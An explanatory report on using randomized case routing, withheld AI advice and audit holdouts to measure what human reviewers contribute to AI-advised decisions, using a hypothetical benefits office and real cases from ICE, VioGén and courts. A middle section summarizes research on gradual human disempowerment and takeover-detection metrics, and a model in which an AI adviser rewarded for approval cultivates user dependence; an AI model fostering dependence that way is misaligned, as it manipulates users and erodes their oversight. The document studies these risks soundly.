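# Randomly assigning human reviewers and AI advice to measure what people contribute to decisions

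## Why approval records do not show what reviewers contribute

In human review of AI advice, an AI system produces a recommendation, a score or a draft, and a human reviewer approves or changes it. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has worked this way since 2013, with software that recommends whether to detain or release people in deportation proceedings. Spanish police use VioGén, which scores the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. Both tools are simple scoring systems compared with the language models of 2026, but the division of labor is the same.

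Organizations that work like this record what the AI advised and what the reviewer decided. The override rate is the share of cases in which the two differ. It is easy to compute, and people infer a great deal from it. They usually want to know the human contribution, which is the difference that human judgment makes to decisions or their results compared with some stated alternative, such as letting the AI decide alone. The override rate is a poor guide to that, and keeping more records of the same kind does not help much. One proposed remedy is to build random assignment into the workflow, so that the organization can compare cases that differ only by chance.

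The example throughout is an invented benefits office where 20 reviewers decide 10,000 cases a month, or 500 each, and an AI system advises "approve" or "deny" on every case. In an ordinary month, the reviewers' decisions match the AI advice on 9,700 cases (97%). They override it on the other 300, about 15 per reviewer. A real agency has had a similar override rate. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, a summary of a government audit, reports that ICE released about 3% of the 339,478 people whom its tool recommended detaining in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

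### What 97% agreement can mean

Suppose the reviewers copy the AI's advice. They open the file, see "deny", skim for anything alarming and click. If the office hid the advice, their decisions would match the AI's in perhaps 80% of cases, and the other 17 percentage points of agreement come from deference. The rules do nothing to prevent this, because reviewers already have full authority to disagree. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research in which people kept formal authority but relied too much on a system's output and judged less well themselves.

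Suppose instead that the reviewers work through every case themselves and still reach the AI's answer. Many claims are easy, and the reviewer and the AI have the same payslips and rules. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this overlap between human and AI information. It finds that the overlap stays roughly constant as the AI grows more capable, provided the AI draws on a fixed pool of accessible sources. If that is right, agreement will stay high indefinitely in some fields of work, even if reviewers never copy the AI.

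A less obvious way to reach 97% is to train the AI on the reviewers' own decisions. If an office uses five years of its decisions as training data, the system learns to predict what its staff would decide. Sometimes there is a good reason to do this. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, proposed using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill in for outcomes that nobody observed. The human contribution in such an office may be large, but it comes from past decisions, which also include whatever mistakes the reviewers used to make. Agreement between the reviewers and the AI is then no evidence that either is right.

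ICE officers overrode 21.9% of their scoring tool's recommendations between July 2012 and December 2013, according to *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. ICE changed the scoring and reported an override rate of 7.6% for January to August 2014. The inspector general was only partly satisfied. ICE said its metrics checked whether the advice matched "the decisions officers would already make", but advice that only repeats those decisions would not improve them. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, followed 19 versions of the tool through 1.4 million cases and concluded that policymakers had edited it to reduce dissent.

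A high approval rate can come from reviewers who copy the automatic score or from reviewers who check every case carefully and find the score sensible. Outside observers tend to assume copying. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that Spanish police keep the automatic score in 95% of cases, and infers that an algorithm is in effect making the decision. (AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the 95% to a 2014 study.) The inference may well be correct, but the 95% figure alone cannot establish it.

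The record does show that 300 decisions would have come out differently last month if the benefits office had let the AI decide everything. This is true whether the reviewers copy the AI or work through the cases themselves. But the record doesn't show whether those 300 changes were improvements, or what would happen if the AI went wrong. If a faulty software update caused the AI to deny 500 valid claims a month, reviewers who copy it would let nearly all of those denials stand, while reviewers who work through the cases would catch most of them, even though the two offices' records were identical before the update.

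ICE supplied a rough version of that test in 2017, when it changed the tool so that it never recommended release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of the change to estimate its effect and found that releases fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers who ignored the advice would have kept releasing people at the old rate, so the advice clearly influenced decisions. But some officers still ordered releases against a recommendation to detain, so not all of them were simply copying the tool. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule those officers, so the drop reflects the whole approval process, not just the first officer's decision.

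Hausman had a counterfactual comparison, which ordinary records lack. Measuring what a reviewer contributes requires knowing how the same case would have gone under another arrangement, but each case is decided under only one. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares a human alone, a human with AI advice, and the AI alone. If an organization provides the advice on a randomly chosen share of cases, the cases with and without it are alike on average, and the paper's method can estimate how well each of the three would decide. It can also evaluate an AI rule that the organization never used. The benefits office provides advice on every case, so it has no examples of its reviewers working unaided.

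### Missing outcomes and uneven caseloads

Checking how decisions turned out, rather than who agreed with whom, gives the office only a partial record, because each decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. This problem is called selective labels. If a reviewer approves a claim, the office may later discover that the claimant was not eligible, but if a reviewer denies it, the office usually never learns whether the claimant had a right to the money. Suppose that 200 of the month's 300 overrides turned an approval into a denial and 100 turned a denial into an approval. The office can follow up the 100 approvals, but for the 200 denials it has only the occasional appeal to go on.

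*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical statisticians knew of a closely related problem much earlier, which they called verification bias. When doctors select which patients get a definitive test, estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong.

More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. The reviewer may have seen or heard something that is not in the file, such as a hesitation on the telephone, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats such private information as a further complication beyond the missing outcomes. Approved and denied claims then differ in ways that analysts cannot adjust for. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the standard statistical corrections often fail even without private information.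 For example, if every reviewer in the office denies a certain kind of claim, there are no approved claims of that kind to reweight.

Comparing the office's 20 reviewers with one another can also mislead, because offices rarely assign cases at random. Suppose that 8,000 of the monthly claims are simple and 2,000 are complex, and that every reviewer would override the AI on 1% of simple claims and 11% of complex ones. The office sends most complex claims to four senior reviewers, who each get 400 of them and 100 simple ones. The other 16 each get 25 complex claims and 475 simple ones. The seniors will override the AI on 9% of their claims, and the others on 1.5%. A manager who saw those figures would conclude that the seniors are six times as independent or stubborn, when all 20 reviewers would have treated any given claim the same way and the difference comes entirely from the mix of cases.

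ICE's records have this flaw. Its tool made no recommendation in 18.4% of the 228,095 decisions that DHS OIG examined. The tool referred complex cases to supervisors, so comparing supervisors with officers would also mean comparing hard cases with easier ones. Koulish and Calvo found that officers' dissent varied with the mix of risks in the local caseload. Dissent also changed over time even though the algorithm stayed the same, falling from 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the 2012 election and later rising from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. Someone who saw only the override rate might have concluded that officers were relying less on their own judgment in 2013 and more in 2016.

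### Why anyone wants a continuing measure

A single good study would show the benefits office what its reviewers contribute this year. The reason to repeat it each year is that reliance on advice may grow with use. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an AI adviser some fraction of the time. The adviser's messages can raise that fraction, and disuse lowers it. His example is a driver who finds an assistant's directions usually right, stops checking them, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone. In this model, a limit on the AI's influence certified once, at deployment, gives no useful bound on the eventual loss. In one worked example, an adviser rewarded for approval has a reason to cultivate dependence in sixteen-round sessions but not in fifteen-round ones. Oberman calls his equation for reliance a caricature,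 and the model proves a possibility rather than measuring anyone, but it is still a decent reason to distrust a one-time check.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest-scale version of this worry. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labor and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. As AI becomes a better substitute for human labor and thought, each firm and agency has its own reason to delegate a little more, and those that refuse lose ground to the rest. The loss of human influence in one system then spreads to others. For example, companies that gain from automation can use their money to influence the state that might have restrained them. No AI has to seek power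 for this to happen. Many small delegations, each sensible on its own, could reduce human influence until people could not regain it.

Kulveit and colleagues want metrics that would detect such a drift, for example the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. They leave open how to tell AI that augments people from AI that displaces them. That is hard to tell in the benefits office because people officially decide all 10,000 cases.

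RAND, an American research organization, has gone furthest in proposing what to monitor. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) observe that no widely accepted metrics exist. They propose metrics based on decisive coalitions, a concept from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of participants who can together settle an outcome. The metrics measure how such coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and whether the members of the smallest are humans or AIs. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations and governments track the human share over the long run and check whether they could still restore human decision-making if necessary. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), a RAND interview, Boudreaux adds plainer warning signs, including how often humans override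 AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide.

The long-run view seems right, and the override rate seems a poor measure by itself. Judged by that rate alone, ICE's rescoring would have looked like a collapse of human judgment. Counting coalitions has a similar weakness if the analyst identifies them from the written rules, because under those rules a benefits reviewer is decisive on every case, even after she stops opening the files.

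Not everyone finds the slide plausible in the first place. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and show societies drifting toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. ICE is a small case on his side. Its officers disliked the tool and resisted it, and policymakers rewrote it. (They mostly pushed for harsher treatment of people whom the tool rated low-risk, so human influence is not always a comfort.)

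Another objection is that people can use AI heavily without losing influence. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that if everyone uses AI to write all their code, they are not necessarily disempowered in any sense that matters. The benefits reviewers might stop rereading simple claims and spend the saved hours on the 2,000 complex ones. They would rely more on AI but might well contribute more to the decisions.

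Users often report something similar. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and found that people consistently linked sustained use to a greater sense of being able to shape their lives. Many also feared that they were losing abilities, and the researchers warn that this sense of agency may not translate into material or lasting gains. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, found that some users apparently followed AI-written scripts for personal decisions word for word. Neither study compares what people did with what they would have done otherwise. The objection is a good argument against counting AI adoption, and it makes a direct measure of contribution more useful.

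### The three devices

The proposal is to create the missing comparisons by randomizing in three ways. Random routing assigns each case to a reviewer at random, with known probabilities, so that all 20 reviewers receive similar caseloads on average. Advice withholding records the AI advice but hides it from the reviewer on a random share of cases, so the office can see what its reviewers decide unaided. An audit holdout gives a random sample of cases to a second reviewer, who decides them without seeing the AI advice or the first decision.

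The three parts come from separate fields. Researchers who study courts have long used the random assignment of judges, experimenters have withheld advice in trials of decision aids, and rechecking a random sample is ordinary quality control. None of the studies and audits named above describes an organization that does all three together, though one may exist.

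## What each kind of randomization measures

To state exactly what each device estimates, let i index the claims in the benefits office and j the reviewers. A is the AI advice on a claim, 1 for "approve" and 0 for "deny". The office records A whether or not anyone sees it. Z is 1 if the office shows the reviewer the advice and 0 if it hides it. D is the final decision, coded like A. Y is the outcome, here 1 if the claimant was entitled to the money and 0 if not. The office normally learns Y only for claims it approves.

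D_i(j, z) is the decision that reviewer j would make on claim i with the advice shown (z = 1) or hidden (z = 0). With 20 reviewers, each claim has 40 potential decisions, but the office observes only one. Where the reviewer's identity doesn't matter, D(1) and D(0) are short for the decisions with and without advice, and E[...] means an average over all claims. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* uses nearly the same notation.

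In the running example, the AI advises approving 4,100 claims a month. The reviewers deny 200 of these and approve 100 that the AI advised denying, so they approve 4,000 in total, or 40% of all claims.

### What the override rate shows without an experiment

The override rate is the probability that D(1) differs from A. The 300 overrides a month are an exact measure of one kind of human contribution, compared with the AI deciding alone. This requires that the office record the advice when the AI gives it, and that the AI would have given the same advice with nobody checking it.

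But the override rate compares the advice with a decision that the advice may already have shaped, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Some laboratory studies avoid this by having people make a decision before they see the advice and then decide again afterward. Even then, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats a case as uninformative if the first decision matched the advice, because the person may have relied on the AI or kept to their own view. The benefits office never collects a first decision, so it cannot tell in which of its 9,700 agreements the reviewer would have decided differently without the advice.

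Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. In ordinary records, a judge swayed by a recommendation would appear simply to have agreed with it, and there could be many such cases.

The override rate also doesn't measure outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who were advised by an algorithm. For each judge, it compares how many released defendants missed court or were arrested again with how many would have done so if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done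 better by choosing their overrides at random. Yet the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a supervisor could not have told them apart from override rates alone.

Some workflows have no override rate. If the AI sorts the queue by urgency, or drafts a letter that the reviewer edits, it may not give a separate "approve" or "deny" to compare with the final decision. The office could count edits, but a reviewer can rewrite every sentence of a letter without changing the decision, or change the decision by editing one word.

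### Random routing and reviewer spread

Under random routing, each reviewer's caseload is a random sample of the same pool of claims. A reviewer's approval rate therefore estimates p_j = E[D_i(j, 1)], the share of all the office's claims she would approve if she handled every one. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) calls this share a decision-maker's propensity and traces comparisons of decision-makers' rates to a 1932 study of New Jersey judges with randomly assigned defendants. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of those convicted, and the most lenient 33.6%.

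Reviewer spread is the standard deviation of these propensities, and to estimate it the office has to subtract the noise. Suppose that the 20 monthly approval rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With 500 claims per reviewer, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, because the sampling variance of a rate is p(1 − p)/n, or 0.4 × 0.6/500. Subtracting the variances gives a reviewer spread of √(4² − 2.2²), or about 3.3 points. If all 20 reviewers applied identical standards, the highest and lowest approval rates in a month would still typically be about 8 points apart, and an office that skipped this step would mistake that gap for a real difference between reviewers.

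The estimate depends on cases actually being assigned at random. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026) compares each US immigration judge only with colleagues who could have received the same case, which rules out comparing judges whose terms never overlapped. It also credits each case to the judge first assigned to it, because a different judge presided at the last hearing in 28.7% of cases and those transfers may not have been random. The benefits office would likewise need to credit each claim to the first reviewer assigned if reviewers can pass awkward claims to a colleague. If the office gives some reviewers a higher chance of receiving certain claims, it can correct for this by weighting, provided it knows the probabilities. The method also assumes that a reviewer's decision on one claim doesn't depend on which other claims she was given.

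The spread in reviewers' approval rates does not measure how much they contribute to decisions, even when cases are assigned perfectly at random. Suppose a software fault makes the AI deny 300 valid claims a month from people with two employers, and all 20 reviewers spot the error and approve the claims. The spread is zero, although the reviewers have corrected 300 wrong denials. Suppose instead that the AI's advice is perfect, but half of the reviewers distrust handwritten forms and deny the valid claims that arrive on them, which are 4% of all claims. Those reviewers' approval rates will be 4 points below their colleagues', and the whole spread will come from their mistakes.

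Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* gives an example of how badly consistency can mislead as a measure of accuracy. Two judges decide every case wrongly in exactly the same way, so they are perfectly consistent. When a third judge joins them and decides every case correctly, the court becomes less consistent but more accurate.

Reviewer spread also doesn't measure how often two reviewers would disagree about the same claim. Two reviewers who each approve 40% of claims might approve the same ones and never disagree, or approve entirely different ones and disagree on 80% of claims. Fischman shows that reviewers with propensities p_j and p_k disagree on at least |p_j − p_k| of cases, and on at most p_j + p_k or 2 − p_j − p_k, whichever is smaller. He applied these limits to two US Supreme Court justices, whose actual disagreement rate is known because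 they vote on the same cases. In the 2000–2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Those rates alone would allow any disagreement rate between 33% and 91%, and the actual rate was 41%.

The office can narrow the range by splitting claims into types. Suppose two reviewers each approve 85% of the 4,000 claims with complete paperwork and 10% of the 6,000 without it, or 40% overall. They can disagree on at most 30% of the complete claims and 20% of the incomplete ones. That is 2,400 claims, so the maximum disagreement falls from 80% to 24%.

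Auerbach and Sobel narrow the range of possible disagreement in another way, by assuming that reviewers decide independently and react in the same direction to evidence missing from the records. Two such reviewers agree at least as often as two people deciding at random at the same rates, so two who each approve 40% of claims can disagree on at most 48%, even without splitting the claims. The assumption sounds reasonable for benefits claims, but routing data cannot confirm it. The gap between spread and disagreement can be wide in practice. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, used the multiple stages of decision to show disagreement on at least 17% of cases, two and a half times the estimate from existing methods.

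Differences in reviewers' approval rates can set a minimum for the number of mistakes. Suppose that ten reviewers would approve 35% of claims and the other ten 45%, and that every claim has one right answer. If the right approval rate is 40%, every reviewer is wrong on at least 5% of claims. If it is 35%, the first ten may make no mistakes, but the other ten are wrong on at least 10%. Whatever the right rate is, at least 5% of the office's decisions are wrong on average, or 500 a month. If the rules instead leave some claims open, so that either answer is acceptable, then by Fischman's reasoning every reviewer can be right only if the rules fail to settle at least 10% of claims. The calculation cannot show which ten reviewers are too strict or too generous, but it would be a good reason to investigate.

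### Advice withholding and the AI's effect on people

Hiding the advice on a random share of claims lets the office estimate E[D(1) − D(0)], the average effect of AI advice on approvals. The estimate is the approval rate when reviewers see the advice minus the rate when they don't. Because the claims are assigned to the two groups at random, the comparison is valid however the reviewers differ from one another.

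This average can be zero even when the advice changes many decisions. Suppose that unaided reviewers would agree with the AI on 80% of claims. Each month, they would deny 1,050 claims that the AI advises approving and approve 950 that it advises denying. They would then approve 4,100 − 1,050 + 950 = 4,000 claims, the same number as they approve with the advice.

For that reason the office should also estimate the change in agreement, Pr(D(1) = A) − Pr(D(0) = A), which here is 97% − 80%, or 17 points. (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge agreed with a risk score about 5.6 points more often when shown it.) The change in agreement is the share of decisions that the advice moved toward the AI's answer minus the share that it moved away. The share moved away is at most 3%, because reviewers who see the advice depart from it only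 that often. So the advice changed between 17% and 23% of decisions, or 1,700 to 2,300 a month, even though the approval rate stayed the same.

The office has to hide the advice completely. If the AI also sorts the queue, a reviewer may guess the advice from a claim's position. The office must also decide what counts as advice, because Albright finds that an explicit recommendation has an effect beyond that of the prediction behind it. Hiding only the "deny" recommendation and leaving a risk score on the screen measures a narrower effect than hiding both. The claimant should not learn which group the claim was in, in case that changes what he does next. Advice on one claim must not affect how the reviewer decides the next, which is doubtful when people see advice all day. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) examines repeated exposure.

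The office can estimate the effect of AI advice on approvals by withholding the advice at random, even without a recorded A. This method therefore works for AI systems that rank or draft, where the override rate does not work. For a system that drafts, the office hides the draft on a random share of claims and compares the decisions on those claims with the decisions on the rest.

A 17-point rise in agreement may mean that reviewers learn from good advice or that they give in to bad advice, so the office also needs outcomes, and it still cannot observe them for claims that it denies. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* has an elegant way around much of this problem. Randomization makes the share of entitled claimants the same in both groups, apart from luck. Every entitled claimant receives either a correct approval or a wrong denial. If advice raises correct approvals by 2 per 100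 claims, it must lower wrong denials by 2 per 100, although nobody has observed a single wrong denial. With invented figures for the benefits office:

| Per 100 claims | Advice shown | Advice hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals | 37 | 35 | +2 |
| Wrong approvals | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Wrong denials | unknown | unknown | −2 |

Total errors fall by 4 per 100 claims. The office learns how much the advice improved its decisions without learning how accurate they are overall. If it considers a wrong denial worse than a wrong approval, it can give wrong denials more weight. The calculation requires equally thorough follow-up in both groups. If the office checks approvals more carefully when the reviewer worked unaided, it will find more wrong approvals in that group even if the true number is the same in both.

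### The AI-only arm and the human effect on outcomes

Randomly withholding AI advice lets researchers compare people who have the advice with people who don't. Many organizations would rather know whether they need the people, which requires a comparison with the AI deciding alone.

Existing records give only a range. The reviewers approved 100 claims against the advice, and the office can follow those up. Suppose that 80 of the claimants were entitled and 20 were not, a net gain of 60 correct decisions. The reviewers also denied 200 claims that the AI would have approved, and nobody knows how many of those claimants were entitled. The reviewers made 260 more correct decisions a month than the AI would have made if none were entitled, and 140 fewer if all were, so the records don't show whether human review helps. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* derives the tightest limits that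 such records allow. The limits tend to be narrower when people and AI agree more often, and data from advice withholding can narrow them further.

An AI-only arm with enough cases would measure the human contribution to correct decisions. The AI decides a random share of claims without review, and some of the people whom a reviewer would have turned away get paid, so the office eventually learns whether they were entitled. The same accounting as before then gives the human contribution as the difference in total errors between the AI with review and the AI alone.

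The arm needs many cases because the two arrangements differ on only 3% of claims. Among 500 AI-only claims, about 10 would be approvals that a reviewer would have stopped. A more efficient version would let reviewers decide every claim, then apply the AI's advice to a random share of the claims where they disagreed with it. But reviewers who knew about this might put less work into disagreeing. Where the law requires a person to decide, the office can use neither version and has only the range.

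An AI-only arm could mislead in two ways, even if it includes many claims. First, it measures the human contribution only at the AI's current quality. If the AI works well all year, the reviewers may appear to contribute nothing, although they would have caught most of the errors from a faulty update. Second, if the arm covers a small share of claims, those claims still benefit from review in the rest of the office. Claimants may fill in their forms honestly because they expect a person to read them, and they will go on doing so while the AI decides 2% of claims alone, but they might stop if the office abolished review.

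### The audit holdout and the unaided baseline

An audit holdout estimates E[D_i(k, 0)], what people would decide on average without advice, because the second reviewer, k, sees none. It takes some staff time but does not affect the claimant.

It also gives the office two decisions on the same claim, which random routing never does. The office can therefore count disagreements directly instead of calculating upper and lower limits on their number. The 1932 study of the New Jersey judges also described an experiment in which more than a hundred mathematics teachers graded the same exam paper. Their scores ran from 28 to 92, and differences between papers could not explain the spread.

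Suppose second decisions differ from first decisions on 20% of the claims in the holdout. Some of these differences might have occurred without the AI, because two people who both work unaided can also disagree. The office can check by including some claims whose first reviewer also worked without advice. If these unaided pairs differ on 18% of claims, then most of the 20% is ordinary human disagreement, and AI advice may have little to do with it.

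It is less certain whether people decide an exercise the way they decide a real claim. Fischman summarizes the usual complaints that judges deciding sample cases on paper hear no advocates, write no reasons and need not think about what happens to anyone. He finds sentencing councils more credible. In these, judges separately recommend a sentence for a real offender and then discuss it. Auerbach and Sobel warn that officials may know how they are supposed to handle a model case but behave differently in real life.

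An office with both devices can test for this by comparing claims decided live with hidden advice to claims in the audit holdout, since both estimate what reviewers do unaided. If live reviewers approve 40% and second reviewers 46%, and the office drew both groups at random from the same staff, people probably decide differently when no money is at stake. The two groups may also have had different information, since the first reviewer perhaps spoke to the claimant and the second had only the file. Either way, the office should trust the live figure more.

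An audit holdout does not solve the selective labels problem, because the office pays nobody based on the second decision. Two people who agree may also share a mistake. If everyone in the office learned the same wrong rule in training, the holdout will show high agreement even when that rule leads to wrong decisions.

### Combining random routing with advice withholding

When a claim arrives, the computer can randomly assign a reviewer and then separately randomize whether to show the advice. Statisticians call this a factorial design. Every claim counts toward both comparisons, so the second randomization requires no extra claims.

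Using both lotteries also lets the office answer questions that it could not answer with either one alone. Suppose two reviewers both override the AI on 3% of claims. When the advice is hidden, the first agrees with it on 78% of claims and the second on 95%. The advice therefore changes a large share of the first reviewer's decisions and few of the second's, which a supervisor who compared only their override rates would miss. If the office withheld advice at random but did not route claims at random, it could still measure the effect of the advice on each reviewer, but it would not know whether the effects differed because of the reviewers or because of the claims they received.

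The office can also compare reviewer spread with and without advice. If the spread is 6 points when reviewers work unaided and 2 points when they see the advice, the AI is making their decisions more uniform. This helps claimants whose results would otherwise depend on which reviewer they got, but it is harmful if the AI is leading reviewers to the same mistake. Without the claims where advice is hidden, the office couldn't tell whether a spread of 2 points came from the advice or from good training.

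There is some evidence that the design should include an AI-only arm as a third part. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people classified statements as true or false. Four of the arrangements covered every combination of whether people saw the AI's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true and whether the AI alone decided the statements it was confident about. Seeing the estimate made people significantly more accurate when they decided every statement, but added almost nothing when the AI handled the confident cases and people decided the rest. An office that tested advice only in its present workflow could therefore conclude that advice was valuable without learning that nearly all of the value came from easy cases the AI could have decided alone.

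People in that experiment put less effort into cases where they saw a confident estimate from the AI, yet they responded too little to these estimates and would have been more accurate copying them. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best mixture of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone on this task. Fact-checking from a database is easier to automate than much of what reviewers do, but the estimate shows how quickly a measurement of human contribution can go out of date.

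### How many claims the office needs

Suppose that the office hides the advice on 5% of claims, or 500 a month, and shows it on the other 9,500. With approval rates near 40%, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is √(0.24/500 + 0.24/9,500), or about 2.2 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or ±4.4 points. After a year, with 6,000 unaided decisions, it is ±1.3 points. Other shares give these margins:

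| Share of claims with hidden advice | Unaided decisions per month | Margin after a month | Margin after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | ±6.9 points | ±2.0 points |
| 5% | 500 | ±4.4 points | ±1.3 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | ±3.2 points | ±0.9 points |
| 20% | 2,000 | ±2.4 points | ±0.7 points |
| 50% | 5,000 | ±1.9 points | ±0.6 points |

Five percent looks like a sensible choice for a permanent scheme, since 50% would require ten times as many unaided decisions and reduce the margin by only somewhat more than half. At 5%, though, one month of data will usually be too little to detect a 2-point rise in approvals caused by advice, and the 2-point gain in correct approvals in the earlier example would take about a year to establish. A 17-point change in agreement is much easier to detect, because its margin after one month is about ±3.5 points.

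Results for individual reviewers are far less precise. One reviewer's monthly approval rate, based on 500 claims, has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so reviewers at 44% and 40% may well have the same standards. Under a 5% scheme, each reviewer makes only 25 unaided decisions a month, and the standard error of the approval rate on those is almost 10 points. A monthly ranking of reviewers would mostly reflect chance. After a year, each reviewer has made 300 unaided decisions, and the office can estimate the effect of advice on that reviewer's approval rate to within about 5.7 points.

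All of these margins are calculated as if decisions were independent, which is optimistic. One reviewer's decisions tend to resemble one another, because she has habits and bad days and may see similar claims in a row, and this correlation widens the intervals. How much it widens them depends on how the office runs the lottery. For random routing, Chyn and colleagues advise that no correction is necessary if the office draws a reviewer separately for each case. If it assigns whole batches or shifts, they advise calculating the standard errors at that level.

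For the same reason, withholding advice for a reviewer's whole day gives a less precise estimate than withholding it on the same number of scattered claims, though it might seem simpler. A reviewer decides about 25 claims a day, so 20 such days would supply the month's 500 unaided decisions. If decisions on the same day have a correlation of only 0.05, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 24 × 0.05, or 2.2, and the monthly margin widens from ±4.4 to ±6.5 points.

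Having only 20 reviewers creates uncertainty that more claims will not remove. The margins above are about right for a lottery on each claim if the office wants to know how advice affects these 20 people. To predict the effect on future staff, it also has to allow for differences among people. If the effect of advice on approvals has a standard deviation of 5 points across reviewers, the margin after a year is about ±2.5 points instead of ±1.3, and even an unlimited number of claims would leave it at about ±2.2.

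## What courts and agencies with random case assignment have learned

Public bodies already assign cases at random, or nearly so, on a large scale. *Randomization in Adjudication* (Samaha, 2008) estimates that lotteries affect perhaps millions of US cases a year, in federal and state courts, immigration courts and disability appeals. The federal trial court in Manhattan requires its clerk to draw a judge for each case at random, in public view, so that every judge gets nearly the same number of cases. *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (2020) reports that in São Paulo's small claims courts, software assigns each case at random as soon as a clerk enters it, and judges cannot choose their cases.

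The US Social Security Administration assigns disability appeals to judges in rotation. Under its *Assignment of Service Area Cases to Administrative Law Judges*, a chief judge hands out the oldest cases first. Rotation is predictable, so someone who knows whose turn is next might time a filing to get the judge they want. If nobody does that, rotation can mix cases across judges about as well as a lottery.

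Courts and agencies that assign cases randomly do so to equalize workloads and promote impartiality. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Hearing Office Case Rotation Among Administrative Law Judges* (2013) quotes the agency's commissioner, who told Congress that rotation "promotes fairness and reduces manipulation of judicial assignment". Levy, in *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, finds little explanation anywhere of why randomness is valuable. Being able to measure how decision-makers differ is a by-product, and the records often lack the data an analyst needs.

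Even so, they show that decisions can depend heavily on who makes them. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that the rate at which disability judges award benefits could vary by as much as 46 percentage points, after adjusting for characteristics of claimants, judges and hearing offices. That gap is very large, though it compares extremes and relies on statistical adjustment, which is a weaker safeguard than a true lottery.

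### How researchers use differences between reviewers

Chyn and colleagues count at least 136 studies that use such differences to estimate how a decision affects people, in areas including pretrial detention, bankruptcy, foster care and patents. This method is called an examiner design. Suppose a strict reviewer in the benefits office approves 35% of her randomly assigned claims and a lenient one approves 45%. Six months later, 20% of the strict reviewer's claimants are behind on their rent, compared with 18% of the lenient reviewer's. The two groups were alike on average, so the 10 extra approvals per 100 claims prevented 2 cases of arrears. An approval therefore reduced the risk of arrears by 2/10, or 20 percentage points. This estimate applies only to claimants whose result depended on which of the two reviewers they got.

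With many reviewers, the estimate is Cov(outcome, p_j)/Cov(D, p_j), where p_j is again the share of claims that reviewer j would approve. If p_j is the same for every reviewer, the denominator is zero and the effect can't be estimated.

Random assignment alone justifies comparing reviewers' approval rates, but researchers need two more assumptions to estimate the effect of an approval. Exclusion means that reviewers affect the outcome only through the decision. This assumption fails if lenient reviewers also tell people about rent subsidies. Monotonicity means that the lenient reviewer would approve everyone whom the strict one would approve. It fails if the lenient reviewer is harder on handwritten forms than the strict one.

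Chyn and colleagues illustrate the method with 91,282 weekend bail cases from Miami-Dade County, Florida, which 146 judges heard in rotating shifts. In a direct comparison, defendants released before trial were 23 percentage points less likely to be convicted. Using the examiner design, they estimated that release reduced the chance of conviction by 43 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 83. A statistical test rejected the combination of strict exclusion and strict monotonicity, so the estimate depends on weaker versions, which require violations to cancel out on average. Drawing a judge whose estimated release rate was 10 points higher raised a defendant's chance of release by only 3 points, because each judge had covered a limited number of shifts and much of the apparent difference between judges was noise.

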